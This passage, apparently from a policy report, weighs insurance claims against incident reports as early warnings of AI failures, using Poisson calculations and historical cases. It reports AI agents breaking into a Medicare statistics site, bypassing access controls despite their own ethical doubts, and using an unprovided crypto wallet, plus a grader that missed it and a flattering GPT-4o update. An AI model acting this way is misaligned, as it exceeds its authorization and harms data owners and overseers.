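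The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government website for Medicare statistics and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament:

| Step | Date | Days since the breach |
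|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | August 12 at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | September 10 | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | September 11 | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness in its website | September 15 | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of its agents' test and training runs, so finding it within 54 days may have been difficult. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because the company already knew about the breach. It emailed an address for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard nothing for another nine days.

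### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, but much of this duty is not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among these rules, so it has very likely been postponed too.

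Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and Orrick's list of changes doesn't include a delay to that duty. These reports could be more useful than many claim files. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says a draft of the accompanying code of practice asked developers for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU authorities don't have to combine the reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many real harms.

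California's incident-reporting law, passed in September 2025, covers only a handful of frontier developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. Neither requires public disclosure. A business's $120,000 loss from wrong refunds would almost certainly fall outside both laws and the Illinois law of July 2026.

### The earlier cases compared

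Insurers' records have a mixed history as a warning system. The table applies the four tests from the beginning.

| Case | Harm on file? | Cause on file? | How soon? | Who acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak soffits in Hurricane Charley | Yes, above the deductible | Yes | Within about a year, though engineers saw the damage too | IBHS, after about 6 years |
| Hyundai and Kia thefts | Yes | The models, but not how thieves started them | 6 to 18 months after claims rose | The carmakers, after more than 2½ years |
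| Firestone tires | Yes, for State Farm's customers | Yes | 21 months before NHTSA's investigation | Nobody, until drivers complained |
| Toyota acceleration | Yes | No | Little or no lead | NHTSA, which already knew |
| Misplaced breathing tubes | Only if the patient or family claimed | Yes | Years after the injuries | Anesthesiologists, who changed their own rules |
| Ransomware through VPN devices | Yes | The device, but often not the flaw | No clear public lead | Insurers, for their own customers |
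| Waymos passing school buses | No | No | Never | Waymo, within eight weeks, without any claims |

Claims gave a clear early warning of a new danger only in the Firestone case, and that warning came from one large insurer, not from data pooled across insurers. The best example of pooled data revealing a hazard is the Hyundai and Kia thefts, but police already had reports of individual thefts.

In the three cases where somebody identified the cause from claims, they had read or heard about individual losses. HLDI and the cyber insurers worked mainly with counts and needed other information to explain why a car or device was involved so often.

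The table can include only hazards that somebody eventually discovered, so it can't show how often claims and incident reports both fail. Incident reports can fail as an early warning even when they describe the hazard, as when a driver described the General Motors ignition fault to NHTSA more than eight years before the recall.

### How many claims an alarm needs

To see how reliably insurers would notice a new defect, suppose ten insurers of equal size together cover 20,000 AI systems and receive five claims a quarter for one type of failure, such as wrongful payments, until a defect triples the rate to 15. Five is a plausible starting rate because 20,000 policies would produce about 55 claims a quarter of all types at the claim frequency of American cyber policies in 2024.

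Even if nothing changes, some quarters will have seven claims and others three. If claims occur independently at an average of m per quarter, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k claims:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

If a pool averages five claims a quarter, it will get 12 or more by chance in about 0.5% of quarters. If a defect raises the average to 15, that share rises to 82%. A pool that investigates at 12 claims would therefore rarely raise a false alarm and would usually catch the defect in the first quarter.

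A single insurer would average only half a claim a quarter, rising to 1.5 if the rate tripled. The lowest alarm threshold that keeps false alarms under 1% is four claims, and at the tripled rate an insurer would reach it in only 7% of quarters. If the defect persisted, that insurer would wait almost four years on average for its alarm. There is a 49% chance that at least one of the ten insurers would notice in the first quarter, but the others would see nothing unusual and might not believe it.

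Miscoding removes much of the advantage of pooling. If adjusters file half of the claims under other causes, the pool normally counts 2.5 claims and must set its alarm at eight. It then detects a tripled claim rate 48% of the time, about as often as ten insurers working separately with every claim coded correctly.

Late claims also make the pool less useful as an early warning. With the reporting delays from the earlier refund example, insurers would know of about 57% of a quarter's losses by the last day of the quarter.

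| Who is watching | Normal claims on file | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of catching a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, all claims in and coded correctly | 5 | 12 | 0.5% | 82% |
| One of the ten insurers | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2% | 7% |
| At least one of the ten | 0.5 each | 4 each | 1.7% | 49% |
| Pool, half of claims miscoded | 2.5 | 8 | 0.4% | 48% |
| Pool on the last day of the quarter | 2.8 | 8 | 0.9% | 61% |
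| Pool on the last day, half miscoded | 1.4 | 6 | 0.3% | 26% |

Waiting another three months for the late claims restores the higher figures, but by then the defect is up to six months old. Liability claims can take much longer to arrive. If only a tenth of them arrive within the quarter, the pool will contain no more claims than a single insurer's complete files, and the chance of detecting the defect falls to 7%.

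Real claims are also less independent than the formula assumes. One lawyer may find several victims of the same old problem, or one insurer may tell its adjusters to start using the code. Either could set off the alarm without a new defect, so a careful pool would set its threshold higher and miss more real defects. The pool would also watch many categories at once. If it tracked the 55 threats that Leung and colleagues list, and each produced five claims a quarter, it should expect about one false alarm a year, which seems manageable.

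More specific descriptions of claims would help more than additional insurers, because "wrongful payment" covers many different failures. Suppose the files record a cause such as "agent changed bank details after reading a web page," which normally produces one claim every two and a half years across the pool. Two such claims in a quarter would be suspicious, and the defect's ten extra claims would almost certainly be noticed. Even on the last day of the quarter, with half of the files missing the cause, the chance of noticing the defect would be 78% instead of 26%.

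This would produce some false alarms. An analyst who tracked 1,000 such causes would find about five pairs every quarter that matched by chance, but one person could read those ten files in a few days. Once a news story reports that AI agents are changing bank details, adjusters can also look for such changes in old files, as State Farm's Boyden did with the tires.

### Small errors by an agent

Suppose a faulty update makes a bookkeeping agent pay some invoices twice. It affects 2,000 of the 20,000 insured businesses, and one in 200 of those loses more than its deductible. That produces ten extra claims, the same increase as in the example above. A pool with complete and correctly coded files would probably notice once the late claims had arrived.

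Incident databases might have no record of the failure, because duplicate payments make dull news and are a little embarrassing to disclose. If each of the 2,000 affected businesses had a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a news story, the chance of at least one story would be 18%. At 1 in 1,000, it would be 86%, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. But a story about one company wouldn't tell readers that 1,999 others had the same problem. Claims are more likely to reveal this failure, provided that enough losses exceed the deductible and adjusters record what the agent did.

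The developer could notice a new failure before it shows up in either claims or incident reports. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI can use AI models to find unknown failures by looking at how users respond. If bookkeepers complain to the agent about duplicate payments, the developer could notice within days. But it can't learn much from bookkeepers who haven't spotted the error, and it doesn't have to tell anyone what it finds.

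### The flattering GPT-4o update

Users noticed that OpenAI had made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025 well before insurance claims could have revealed it. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, and no insurer could have received, investigated and compared claims in the week or so before OpenAI withdrew the change.

The more serious danger is that a flattering chatbot may agree with someone who is suicidal or delusional. Users' complaints in April couldn't show how often that happened. Families have since brought wrongful-death lawsuits against chatbot companies. Mengesha and colleagues note that the people who died had often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Most such cases would be hard to trace to one week's update, and a claim would list the date of the death as the date of loss, rather than the date of the update.

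Insurers wouldn't learn of these lawsuits much earlier than the public either, because the press reports them when they are filed. Insurers would know more than the public only about demands that companies settled privately and chat records that lawyers obtained but never made public.

Annual statistics would miss the update. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that chatbots gave the same share of bad answers from January 2024 to July 2025, so their estimate can't reflect a bad week in April. They acknowledge that comparing whole years hides temporary problems. OpenAI's own conversation records, sorted by day and model version, would be the best place to look for the update's effects.

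### An unauthorized act without a loss

Claims data can't reveal a failure if nobody seeks payment for it. In one of OpenAI's published cases, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical, but it went ahead. An AI model used to grade other models' work did not consistently mark the behavior as a problem.

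The Medicare breach might have led to a claim if the agency had been insured for the cost of investigating it. But the agency learned of the breach from OpenAI's email, so the claim would have come at least 83 days after the event. An insurer can't learn of a failure before the developer does if the victim depends on the developer to find out about it.

Incident reports therefore show this kind of failure before claims do, though often not quickly. Outsiders found the wiki posts because the agents left them on a public website. If an agent reads private files and changes nothing, the only evidence may be in the developer's records and the server's logs, so someone has to check them to find the failure.

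Incident reports are most useful when the behavior they describe could later cost somebody money. In June 2026, an OpenAI model found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and used it to make a payment, although the testers had not given it the wallet. OpenAI discovered this in September. An insurer that reads the report can ask its customers, before the first claim, whether their agents can access payment accounts.
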